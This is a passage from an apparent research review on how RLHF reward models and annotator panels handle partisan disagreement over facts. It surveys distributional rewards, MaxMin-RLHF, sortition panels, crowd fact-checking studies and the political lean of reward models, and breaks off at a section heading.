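Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that ordinary reward models follow the Borda count, propose a different remedy. Their distributional preference learning replaces an answer's single score with a range of scores. In one version, the reward model gives each answer a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely annotators' scores spread around the mean. The chance that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b is

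P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which is S-shaped like the logistic. Training chooses the means and spreads that make the recorded labels most probable. The method doesn't need to know who the annotators are.

An equal panel in the running example prefers "true" to "false" 55% of the time. A small gap between the means with a small spread would produce that figure, as would a gap and spread both ten times larger. Distinguishing a divided panel from an indifferent one therefore requires comparisons with other answers. Indifferent annotators would nearly always prefer "true" to a rambling, irrelevant reply. On a divided panel, many members of group B might prefer even that reply to "true", and the model would learn a wide spread for "true". That spread would show that the panel was split, but not which annotators were on which side.

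The spread can also reveal problems with a whole data set. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. The rest comes from hidden context, such as an annotator's party or instructions. The share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 when the two were combined. A developer could run the same check on political questions before relying on a single score for each answer.

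They also suggest ranking answers cautiously, by the 1st percentile of their scores instead of the mean. In their test with jailbreak prompts, a model that ranked answers this way preferred the harmful answer 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only two percentage points lower. The improvement came from the cautious ranking, since the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time when it ranked by the mean.

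This caution helps a model avoid dangerous answers, but it is less suitable for facts. Group B strongly dislikes "true" and group A strongly dislikes "false", so both answers have a poor 1st percentile and "disputed" probably wins. Even if only 2% of annotators firmly rejected the statement that the Earth is round, its 1st percentile would reflect their view, and the rule would let them veto a well-established fact.

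### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with what they call an impossibility result. On the panel that is 60% group A, a single reward model learns the pooled average of 62% for "true", which is 28 points below group A's rate and 42 points above group B's. Each distance is the 70-point gap between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the panel. Small groups with unusual preferences are therefore furthest from the average.

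The theorem extends this to the trained language model. It sets a minimum for how much worse that model serves a group than a model trained for that group alone would. The minimum rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the annotators shrinks. Chakraborty and colleagues propose an alternative, but if two groups want opposite verdicts, no method can fully satisfy both with one answer. In that case, the alternative can only change how the dissatisfaction is divided between them.

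Their method first sorts annotators into groups by their labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices, refits each reward model on the labels of its assigned annotators, and repeats the assignment and refitting. It then trains the language model in small steps, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and adjusting the model to raise that group's reward, subject to the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

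On the running example, this objective runs into a problem with measurement. Comparisons reveal how much higher a group scores one answer than another, but not where its scale starts. Finding the worst-off group means comparing levels of reward between groups, so somebody has to choose a zero point for each scale. If the only answers are "true" and "false" and there is no penalty, the choice changes the result:

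| Zero point on each group's scale | How often the model answers "true" |
|---|---|
| Midway between the two answers | 50% |
| The answer the group likes less | 39% |
| The answer the group likes more | 61% |

In each case the model learns to answer more or less at random, because that leaves the two groups equally well off. If the model can also answer "disputed" and neither group much minds that answer, the objective favours "disputed" every time. Answering "disputed" may be a good compromise when the groups differ in taste, but it is a mistake if the evidence has settled the claim.

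The objective also ignores group size. If the sorting step produced a group of 2% of annotators who believed a conspiracy theory, the method would protect their reward as much as that of the other 98%.

In the first experiment, 80% of simulated annotators liked positive film reviews and 20% liked short ones. A single reward produced positive but long-winded text, whereas the new method produced text that was both positive and short. The two groups' wishes were compatible, which is not the case when annotators disagree about whether a claim is true. The other experiments did not test that kind of disagreement either.

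A larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. When the ratio of majority to minority annotators rose to ten to one, a single reward model's accuracy in predicting the minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%. For one pair of groups, answers from the language model trained on the ten-to-one data beat the starting model's in 56% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. The new method's win rates were 58% by the majority's standard and 56% by the minority's. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

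### Panels drawn by lottery

Sortition means choosing decision-makers by lot, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) use it to choose annotators. They worked with PRISM, a public data set in which people from several countries rated models' answers during conversations and gave details about themselves.

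The panel quotas matched US adults on seven characteristics: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. An algorithm called LEXIMIN then designed a lottery over all the panels that met the quotas. It maximizes the lowest chance any person has of being selected, then the second lowest, and so on, so that people from scarce groups are not excluded. The largest feasible panel had 145 members.

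Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. In the "Hard Panel" condition, they drew one panel and trained only on its members' preferences, weighted equally. In the "Soft Panel" condition, they kept everyone and weighted each person by their chance of selection, so someone with a 30% chance counted three times as much as someone with a 10% chance. They proved that the Soft Panel training objective equals the average of the Hard Panel objective over all the panels the lottery could draw.

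For comparison, they trained models on unweighted data from all the annotators and on data from a subset that PRISM's creators had selected to represent the United States. They also included a base model that they did not train further. They used DPO on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and gave every trained model the same number of updates.

The test used a 75-clause "constitution" from a separate project, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for AI behaviour. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the five models' answers to every question five times. The table gives the results for the largest model. Scores range from 0 (always ranked last) to 4 (always ranked first).

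| Training data | Annotators | Preference pairs | Average uses of each pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394, weighted | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All annotators | 1,394, unweighted | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None (base model) | – | – | – | 1.49 |

The Hard Panel model beat the model trained on all annotators in 61.8% of comparisons, and the Soft Panel model did so in 52.0%. The order was the same for all three model sizes and under six ways of combining the rankings.

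Sana and colleagues conclude that representative panels bring models closer to the public's values, but the evidence is weaker than the consistent ranking suggests. If representativeness caused the improvement, the soft version should have improved about as much as the single panel, because the two have the same objective on average. It gained only 0.08 over the unweighted data, while the single panel gained 0.53. Some of that 0.08 may also come from the soft version giving prolific annotators less weight.

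Repetition is another possible explanation, because the models trained on each pair most often did best. Sana and colleagues retrained the two small-data models for fewer steps, so that training changed them as much overall as it changed the other models, and the ranking stayed the same. But those two models were still trained on each pair about 13 and 7 times. The experiment also had no random panel of 145 people for comparison and used only one draw from the lottery, so the lottery panel's success may also be partly due to luck.

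Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States, and the quotas did not cover political party. The judge was a language model that ranked answers by how well they fitted principles, not by whether they were correct.

On a factual question, sortition would reproduce the public's division. If the parties were equal in size, 55% of the public would favour "true" in the running example. A simple random panel of 145 would still have a majority for "false" about 11% of the time, and quotas that were not based on party would do little to prevent this. The soft version removes this element of chance, but its result still depends on party sizes. In a country where only 40% of people supported group A's party, a perfectly representative panel would favour "false".

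### Whether models can predict disagreement

Jury learning depends on predicting individual annotators' labels, which is harder on some data than others. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, compared several prediction methods on five data sets. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on the toxicity data, for which Gordon and colleagues had designed it. One possible reason is that only 40% of annotators there appeared in both the training and test sets, compared with at least 85% in the other data sets.

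One model, which directs each prediction to specialised sub-networks according to the annotator's demographics, did best where annotators disagreed a lot and their demographics predicted their ratings. Partisan factual claims may well meet both conditions, but none of the five data sets covers them.

A cheaper approach is to ask a language model to predict how annotators would disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* with 60 combinations of model and prompt, on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought and which developers train on problems with checkable answers.

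On items that strongly divided annotators, the reasoning models won only 18% of matched comparisons. Making them think for longer rarely helped. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did help, which suggests that the training caused the problem, not reasoning itself. In 40 sampled cases where the two kinds of model gave different predictions, the reasoning models usually made predictions as if everyone would apply the annotation guidelines the same way, while the ordinary models accounted for people's different backgrounds.

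Without examples in the prompt, the models did worse on average than if they had always guessed an even split, and this matters more than which models did best. Ni and colleagues chose items on which between a third and a half of annotators held the minority view, so always guessing an even split would have been wrong by at most 17 percentage points. The reasoning models were wrong by 22 to 26 points on average, depending on the data set. Ordinary models were wrong by 19 to 24 points when they reasoned first and by 22 to 29 when they answered at once.

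Always guessing an even split would fail on ordinary items, where most people agree, and the models had trouble telling which items were divisive. For preferences between chatbot answers, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement never exceeded 0.23. Small models that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of human labels did better on several data sets, but their correlation for chatbot answers was no higher. The models tested were from early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

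Developers might also try to replace annotators by telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 models on rating politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Without such instructions, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Adding a demographic profile moved the models' ratings closer to those of real annotators from majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. The researchers did not test party profiles or factual claims, but the result is a reason to check simulated partisans against real ones before using them on a jury.

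### What kind of neutrality results

Sortition and jury learning with equal seats both offer a fair say in the decision, but a fair say is not one of the four meanings of neutrality and does not guarantee any of them. Suppose a mirror-image claim favours group B, and each group is as united as before, so that 80% of group B and 10% of group A call it true. A panel with equal seats averages 45% and rejects the claim, although it accepted group A's claim at 55%. Group A wins both times because it is more united, so the panel fails equal treatment and verdict parity. A developer could adjust the seats until each side lost equally often, but that would mean picking the jury to produce verdicts chosen in advance.

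Cautious distributional rewards and the worst-off-group objective come closer to equal approval because both avoid answers that one side strongly rejects. They do not ensure that the two sides approve equally, and on factual questions they favour the answer "disputed" whatever the evidence shows. The spread of scores is more useful as information that a model could report alongside its verdict, to show that the public is divided, provided that the verdict came from a source other than these scores.

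None of these methods provides error parity. They learn about a claim only from annotators' labels and characteristics, and party loyalty can produce the same labels whether the claim is true or false.

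## Experiments on how partisans judge facts

In the running example, 90% of one group and 20% of the other call the same claim true, but those numbers are invented. Researchers have measured real gaps by asking Democrats and Republicans to judge news stories and politicians' statements that professional fact-checkers have also judged. The two sides usually agree much more than in the example, but they disagree more about political stories than about other stories, and the gap changes with the instructions and rewards that raters receive.

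### Small crowds and professional fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers are too few to keep up with social media. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether ordinary people could do some of the fact-checkers' work. Facebook supplied articles that its software had selected because they were widely shared, likely to be misleading, or about civic or health topics. The team used 207 whose headline or opening made a factual claim.

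Three freelance fact-checkers researched every article. The crowd consisted of 1,128 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each saw only the headline and opening of 20 articles and spent about 36 seconds on each. Both groups scored the articles on seven aspects of accuracy, and the researchers averaged the seven scores into one rating.

The team then simulated crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When 26 raters could see who had published each article, their average rating was higher for a true article than for an untrue one in 86% of randomly chosen pairs. The ratings from a crowd of 22 had a correlation of 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average rating, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This was slightly higher than the fact-checkers' correlation with one another, which was 0.62.

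Crowds of Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than crowds of Republicans did, even on articles that were not about politics. But an all-Democrat crowd did not agree with them significantly more than a balanced crowd did. Individual errors tend to cancel out in an average, so including the raters who agreed less made little difference. The gap between the parties on non-political articles suggests that a political slant among the fact-checkers does not fully explain it. The gap may partly reflect who signs up for Mechanical Turk, and Allen and colleagues warn that their sample did not represent the country.

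*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reported less encouraging results. The team collected ratings of 135 popular articles, mostly from low-quality news sites, within three days of publication. The majority vote of 25 random people matched the professionals' most common verdict on 62% of the articles, compared with 69% for a single professional. Most of the machine-learning methods the team tried for combining the crowd's answers did not improve on simple rules. But according to Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox*, two methods reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a professional on the same articles. One used answers from 25 ordinary people, and the other used answers from 10 people with high political knowledge.

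*Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time* (2021), from the team's research centre at New York University, CSMaP, concludes that ordinary users cannot identify false news effectively in real time, compared with professionals. The numbers are less decisive, because with 135 articles each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, and even the gap between 62% and 69% could be due to chance. However, 68% was the best result from many attempts, so it probably overstates how well the crowds performed.

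Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, asked new raters to judge articles from both studies and offered several reasons why the conclusions differ.

The most important difference between the studies is how each team set its benchmark. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with only one other. An average is easier to match because it smooths out individual quirks. By a rough calculation, the crowd's correlation of 0.66 with the average corresponds to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, which is below the 0.62 that fact-checkers achieved with each other. On equal terms, the crowd came close to matching a professional but fell short, which is roughly what Godel and colleagues found. Godel and colleagues' benchmark was imperfect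 too, because they marked the single professional against a smaller panel than the one they used for the crowd.

Timing may also matter, because Allen and colleagues collected their ratings weeks or months after publication, when corrections could have circulated. The choice of articles seems to matter less, because Resnick and colleagues got broadly similar results with both sets.

### Looking for evidence

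The main purpose of the experiment by Resnick and colleagues was to see whether research brings the two sides together. They collected 374 articles, six of which went offline before the study was complete. For each article, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated how misleading it was, from 1 to 7. Each rater worked under one of three conditions:

- **No research**: raters opened the article and then judged it.
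- **Own search**: raters first had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found.
- **Shared links**: raters reviewed up to four links from the people who had searched, including the most popular choice among liberals, among moderates and among conservatives.

Four experienced journalists also researched and rated the articles. The table gives the correlation between the average liberal and average conservative ratings, then the number of raters whose average predicted a journalist's rating as well as other journalists could.

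| | No research | Own search | Shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal–conservative correlation, all articles | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Political articles from Allen and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Non-political articles from Allen and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Articles from Godel and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Raters needed to match one journalist | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Raters needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 16 | more than 54 |

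Even without research, liberals and conservatives mostly agreed about which articles were misleading. The judgments of two random groups of 18 people who had searched for evidence had a correlation of only 0.94, so perfect agreement was not attainable. The two sides disagreed more about political articles, and research most clearly increased their agreement on those. Research made almost no difference to partisan agreement on the articles from Godel and colleagues.

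These correlations can be high even when liberals and conservatives rate articles differently. If conservatives had rated every article one point more misleading than liberals did, the correlation would still have been 1. It could also be high if the two groups agreed on most of the hundreds of articles but disagreed sharply on a few. The results therefore suggest that most news does not divide raters by party, but they do not rule out a 70-point gap on a particular claim.

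Shared links produced the most agreement between the two sides, but large groups predicted journalists' ratings better when everyone had searched separately. Resnick and colleagues suspect that people who read the same few links make the same mistakes, which averaging cannot remove. Condorcet's theorem requires people's mistakes to be independent. A developer who chose instructions only to reduce partisan disagreement would have picked the shared links and got less accurate labels.

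Some of the improvement may also have come from losing careless raters. Only 28% of the people assigned to search passed the qualifying stage, compared with about 40% in the other two conditions, because the instructions were harder and more people dropped out. A developer who wants accurate labels has reason to use a demanding task either way, but only an effect of the searching itself would show that evidence changes partisans' minds.

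### Party, ideology and liking the speaker

Studies of politicians' statements show how much the result depends on what researchers mean by a rater's politics. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020) had roughly 600 American crowd workers judge the truth of 120 statements by American politicians and 60 by Australian ones. Raters saw the speaker's name and the year, and had to find a web page to support their judgment, using a search engine that hid fact-checkers' verdicts. Ten people judged each statement on each of three scales, with 3, 6 or 101 levels.

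The scale made little difference to how well the crowd matched the experts. Individual raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance, whichever scale they used, but their average ratings separated true statements from false ones fairly well once the researchers merged neighbouring categories. The average also worked better than a majority vote, which tended to rate false statements as too true. Developers who reduce graded judgements to a vote between two answers may lose accuracy in the same way.

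Roitero and colleagues measured how well each person told true statements from false ones. Supporters of different parties did not differ significantly, but self-described liberals did better than self-described conservatives by roughly a third of a standard deviation. Opponents of a wall on the Mexican border also did better than its supporters. Views on climate regulation made no significant difference.

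Earlier data had suggested that Republicans and very conservative raters overestimated how true statements were. In a follow-up reported in *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano (2023) tested preregistered hypotheses on 302 new American workers, who judged the same American and Australian statements. This time, the rater's party had no significant effect on the average error, and raters did not significantly favour statements from their own side.

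The more a rater liked a politician, the more the rater overestimated the truth of that politician's statement, with a correlation of 0.25. Most people prefer politicians from their own party, so partisanship could still influence ratings in this way. Raters also overestimated truthfulness in general, by 0.33 on a scale from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and more confident raters made larger errors.

The absence of a party effect is weak evidence that none exists. A third of the statements came from Australian politicians, in whom few Americans have a partisan stake, and only about 80 of the raters were Republicans. It is also odd that just over half of the sample supported the border wall, since 53% were Democrats and 27% Republicans. Roitero and colleagues cite a 2019 Pew survey in which 82% of Republicans supported a wall and 93% of Democrats opposed it. At those rates, about 46% of this sample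 would have supported the wall even if everyone outside the two parties had been in favour. Opinions may have shifted since 2019, but some raters may also have answered carelessly, which would hide an effect of party.

The studies also measured different things. Allen and colleagues compared how closely each party's supporters agreed with fact-checkers, whereas Soprano mainly tested whether raters favoured their own side's statements. A group can be less accurate without favouring its own side, for instance because its members know less about the news, and two groups that favour their own sides equally can be equally accurate. Favouritism is the greater danger for preference training because it makes the pooled label depend on the mix of annotators.

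### Paying for correct answers

People who give a partisan answer may not believe it. Some may know the truth but prefer to show support for their party, and others may not know the answer and guess in their party's favour. Political scientists have tried to tell these cases apart by paying people for correct answers.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) asked Americans about facts that reflect well or badly on a party, such as unemployment and war casualties under President George W. Bush. Small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap fell by about 80%.

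The second payment matters because paying only for correct answers may not stop people who don't know the answer from giving the partisan one. Suppose a Republican gets ten cents' worth of satisfaction from saying that unemployment rose under a Democratic president. Without payment, the Republican says so whatever the truth. If a correct answer earns a dollar, a Republican who is 70% sure that unemployment fell expects 70 cents from saying so and 40 cents from the partisan answer, and so answers honestly. A Republican who has no idea expects 50 cents from "fell" and 60 cents from "rose", and still gives the partisan answer. Offering 65 cents for "don't know" would change the uninformed Republican's answer but not the better-informed Republican's.

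In *You Cannot Be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) found a similar pattern in people's reports about the economy, using two nationally representative surveys. They offered some people money for accuracy and showed others an on-screen appeal to answer accurately. Both methods significantly reduced partisan differences. In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, Martel, Allen and colleagues cite a later experiment on news headlines in which payment made people more accurate and less partisan.

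Paying people for correct answers may not reveal what they believe, however. A Republican who distrusts official statistics might still know which figure the researchers will count as correct, and give it for the money. The partisan gap would then narrow even though nobody had changed their mind or stopped pretending.

Two results suggest that this is not the full explanation. An appeal to be accurate narrowed the gap with no money at stake, although some people may have wanted to please the researchers. The gap also shrank further when people could take a smaller payment for answering "don't know". People who were sure which answer the researchers would mark as correct had no reason to take that payment, so the further drop suggests that many partisan answers were guesses.

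Each explanation has a different consequence for annotators:

- **If partisans are cheering**, their labels exaggerate the real disagreement, and a reason to be accurate would make the labels more informative.
- **If they are guessing**, a forced choice between two answers turns ignorance into a partisan label. Developers should let annotators say that they don't know, and reward them for doing so honestly. The option alone may not be enough, since raters in the experiment by Resnick and colleagues used a similar one less than 3% of the time.
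- **If they are predicting the answer key**, payment only makes the labels look less partisan, and it has the same drawback as "gold-standard" labels that developers write themselves.

Professional annotators don't necessarily answer more honestly than volunteers. A flat fee per label pays the same for a partisan answer as for an accurate one, so it doesn't discourage cheering. Only payment for correct answers does, and someone must first establish what those answers are. Developers could pay for accuracy on settled questions and mix in disputed ones without saying which are which. This might encourage annotators to be careful throughout, though they could often guess which questions could be graded.

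### Whether political motives can help

Martel and colleagues dispute the assumption that partisan motives always make raters less accurate. They consider volunteers who can flag a social media post as misleading or ignore it. In their model, the benefit of flagging a post is

U = β₁ × (1 if the post is false) + β₂ × (1 if it favours the other side, −1 if it favours the rater's own side) − 1

Here β₁ is how strongly the rater wants to be accurate, and β₂ is how strong the partisan motive is. The final 1 represents the time and effort that flagging takes. A logistic curve converts this benefit into a probability of flagging. Martel and colleagues make the curve very steep, so raters flag almost every post with a positive benefit and almost none with a negative one.

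| Accuracy motive β₁ | Partisan motive β₂ | Posts the rater flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | False posts that favour the other side |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | All posts that favour the other side, true or false |
| 1.5 | 0 | All false posts |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | False posts that favour the other side |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | All posts that favour the other side, true or false |

A moderate partisan motive improves a rater's flags when the rater has little motive to be accurate, because it gives them a reason to make the effort. If the rater would make the effort for accuracy alone, partisanship can only make the flags worse. In both cases, a very strong partisan motive makes the rater ignore the truth.

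In the survey experiment, Martel and colleagues showed 2,380 Americans a feed of 80 headlines. Twenty were entertainment stories, and the other 60 were divided evenly between true and false and between the two parties. Participants could flag any headline but had to explain each flag in writing. The researchers measured political motivation by combining dislike of the other party, strength of opinion on political issues and political knowledge.

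Almost a third of participants flagged nothing. The more motivated half placed 10,259 flags, 77% of them on false headlines, and the less motivated half placed 5,305, 61.5% of them on false headlines. On average, the more motivated participants flagged about 22% of the false headlines and 4% of the other headlines, compared with 9% and 3% for the less motivated. The more motivated participants' flags were also more partisan.

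In the same data, whether a headline was true affected participants' flagging much more than which party it favoured. The odds that a participant would flag a false headline were about 26% higher if it favoured the other party. Among headlines that favoured the other party, the odds were nearly five times as high for false ones as for true ones. But the false headlines came from a fact-checking website, and some may have been easier to recognise as false than the claims that divide the parties most bitterly.

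For the field test, Martel and colleagues used the first five months of the programme that became Community Notes, in which users of X, then called Twitter, write corrections to misleading posts. They estimated users' politics from the accounts they followed. More extreme users wrote more notes, but their notes were about as accurate as those of less extreme users. Professional fact-checkers also judged a sample of 461 posts, and they agreed that the post was misleading for 79% of the notes in both groups (632 of 801 by more extreme users and 314 of 397 by less extreme users). A later version of the work, *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, adds that politically motivated users' ratings are high-quality and do not undermine the system's results.

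This supports the advice not to exclude partisans from a volunteer scheme, but it is weaker evidence for the claim about motives. The survey's measure of motivation includes political knowledge, which Allen and colleagues had already linked to agreement with fact-checkers. Dislike of the other party and strength of opinion each gave similar results on their own, but people who care about politics also tend to know more about it. The study also did not experimentally vary how partisan participants were.

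The field data also fit the model imperfectly. In the model, raters never flag a true post that favours their own side, so every flag against their own side should be right. But about 71% of the notes on posts favouring the writer's own side were right, compared with 81% of those on posts favouring the other side. Errors in classifying posts and users by party could explain some of this mismatch. The sample included only posts that someone had already flagged, so it does not show how many misleading posts partisans ignored.

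In the model, partisanship helps because it motivates people to do work they would otherwise skip. Even if the model is right, this benefit does not extend to most preference training, because annotators who compare two answers have to choose one, and either choice takes the same effort. Suppose the accurate label is worth β₁ to them and the label that suits their party is worth β₂. If the two labels are the same, annotators give that label even without a partisan motive. If the labels differ, they give the accurate one when β₁ is larger and the partisan one when β₂ is larger. A partisan motive therefore cannot make a label more accurate in this forced choice, and it sometimes makes the label less accurate.

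Voluntary flagging can also produce politically skewed data even when the flags are accurate. About 83% of the notes in the field sample were on posts that favoured the other side. If most volunteers supported one party, most corrections would fall on the other, even if every correction was right. A model trained on those corrections would be given many examples of one side's falsehoods and few of the other's. A developer who uses volunteers' flags therefore has to check which side the volunteers support as well as how often they are right. The same applies to feedback buttons in a chatbot, because using them is also voluntary.

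### How often fact-checkers agree

These experiments, like many tests of language models, treat professional fact-checkers or journalists as the standard, but professionals often disagree. The three fact-checkers hired by Allen and colleagues could call an article true, misleading or false, or say that they could not tell. All three gave the same verdict on 49.3% of the articles, only two agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Two of them chosen at random therefore agreed about 63% of the time, so a model that exactly reproduced one fact-checker's verdicts would score only about 63% if a tester marked it against another's.

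The fact-checkers' disagreements do not seem to come from careless work. In a trial round, they spent up to 30 minutes on each article and then discussed their differences, and Allen and colleagues judged the disagreements to be reasoned. Other professionals show similar levels of agreement. In the study by Resnick and colleagues, the four journalists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.65 with each other, and one journalist said they had too little information to judge 54 of the articles. Allen and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.66 between the ratings of FactCheck.org and PolitiFact, and another comparison of well-known organisations that found agreement as low as 0.47.

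The three fact-checkers agreed less about political articles (a correlation of 0.56) than about non-political ones (0.69). The articles were difficult to rate, since Facebook's software had flagged many of them as suspicious and an article can mix true and false claims. Fact-checkers would presumably agree more often about a single well-documented claim, such as the cause of recent warming.

The average ratings of the three fact-checkers correlated at 0.81 with those of a separate panel of four journalists, a much higher correlation than between individuals' ratings. A test that relies on one fact-checker's verdict for each claim is therefore considerably less reliable than one that uses a panel. A tester measuring error parity could also remove the claims on which the panel was split and report whether the model still makes equal numbers of errors on each side.

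A panel cannot remove a bias that its members share. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans, and half of all Americans, said that fact-checkers are biased. In the experiment by Resnick and colleagues, among people who had searched for evidence, about two liberals or five to six conservatives were needed to predict a journalist's rating as well as another journalist could. Either the liberals were better at judging articles or they shared the journalists' slant. Resnick and colleagues concede that they cannot tell which from their data, and hiring more journalists with similar views would not answer the question.

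## Experiments on reward models and fine-tuned models

The raters in those experiments judged articles and statements, but nobody used their answers to train a model. Other researchers have studied training directly by comparing models before and after preference training, measuring which political statements get high scores from reward models, and training separate models on the ratings of liberals and conservatives.

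### The shift after human feedback

The best-known early study is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023), which put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, it compared the probabilities a model gave to the options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The comparison gives a score from 0, when the two are as far apart as possible, to 1, when they match exactly.

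The table compares davinci, an OpenAI model that had only gone through pretraining, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
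| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people that Santurkar and colleagues describe is only relative. The later model matched every group in the table less well than the earlier one did, but its match with liberals and the wealthy fell the least.

The match between the model's answers and those of human groups fell because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while people in any real group disagree. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. When the researchers exaggerated each group's most popular answers in the same way, the model's answers came close to the exaggerated answers of liberals and moderates. Training with a weak penalty would produce this pattern, because it turns a modest majority among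 annotators into near-certainty, but the experiment could not establish that this was the cause.

The groups that text-davinci-003 matched best resembled the annotators OpenAI had described for an earlier model, who were mostly young and had college degrees. The resemblance is suggestive, but OpenAI had not published the data or the annotators behind its commercial models, and Santurkar and colleagues warn against inferring one from the other. AI21's model trained on human feedback shifted less. Its predecessor matched conservatives better than liberals by 0.014, and the newer model matched liberals better by 0.008. For OpenAI's models, the lead for liberals grew from 0.001 to 0.038. Human feedback therefore has no fixed political effect. The survey questions mostly concerned opinions, so these shifts do not show that either company's training made its models less accurate.

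### Reward models trained on true statements

Preference data usually rewards several qualities, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, and any of them could have caused the shift. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) isolated truthfulness by training reward models only on truthfulness data.

To measure political lean, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. In an example about family leave from an MIT News article on the work, the left-leaning statement was that the law should require employers to offer it, and the right-leaning one was that employers should decide. A reward model leans left on this measure if it gives the left-leaning statements higher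 scores on average.

The team first tested three public reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. All three leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further left. The models also differed in training data and methods, so size may not explain the difference.

They then trained their own reward models, starting from Pythia language models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They used four sets of true and false statements:

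- TruthfulQA, which covers questions that tend to draw false answers from language models
- FEVER, which contains facts about people, places and things from Wikipedia
- SciQ, which contains science questions
- 4,000 simple statements that GPT-4 and Gemini had written, about 90–95% of which were clearly true or false when the researchers checked a sample

The training items were deliberately mundane, such as the true statement that the British Museum is in London and the false statement that the Danube is the longest river in Africa. The researchers paired true items with false ones and trained each model to score the true one higher. They searched for political items by keyword, checked the matches by hand and removed the political ones, which made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets.

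The team trained models of three sizes on four data sets, repeating each of the 12 combinations five times with different splits of the data. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap usually grew with model size. If the combinations were independent and equally likely to lean either way, the chance of at least 11 leaning left would be 0.3%. But all 12 used the same family of models and the same test statements, so they are much weaker evidence than 12 independent results.

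The lean varied by topic. In the table, a positive number means that right-leaning statements scored higher. Each figure is the sum of the general effect of a statement's lean and the topic's own effect, both from a regression by Fulay and colleagues. The two columns use different reward scales, so only the signs and the order of topics can be compared between them.

| Topic | Three public reward models | Reward models trained on truth |
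|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

On taxation, both kinds of reward model scored right-leaning statements higher. On the death penalty, the models trained on truth leaned right while the public ones leaned left. Because the lean varies considerably by topic, a model that looked neutral on average could still lean strongly on particular topics.

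### Why the truth-trained models leaned left

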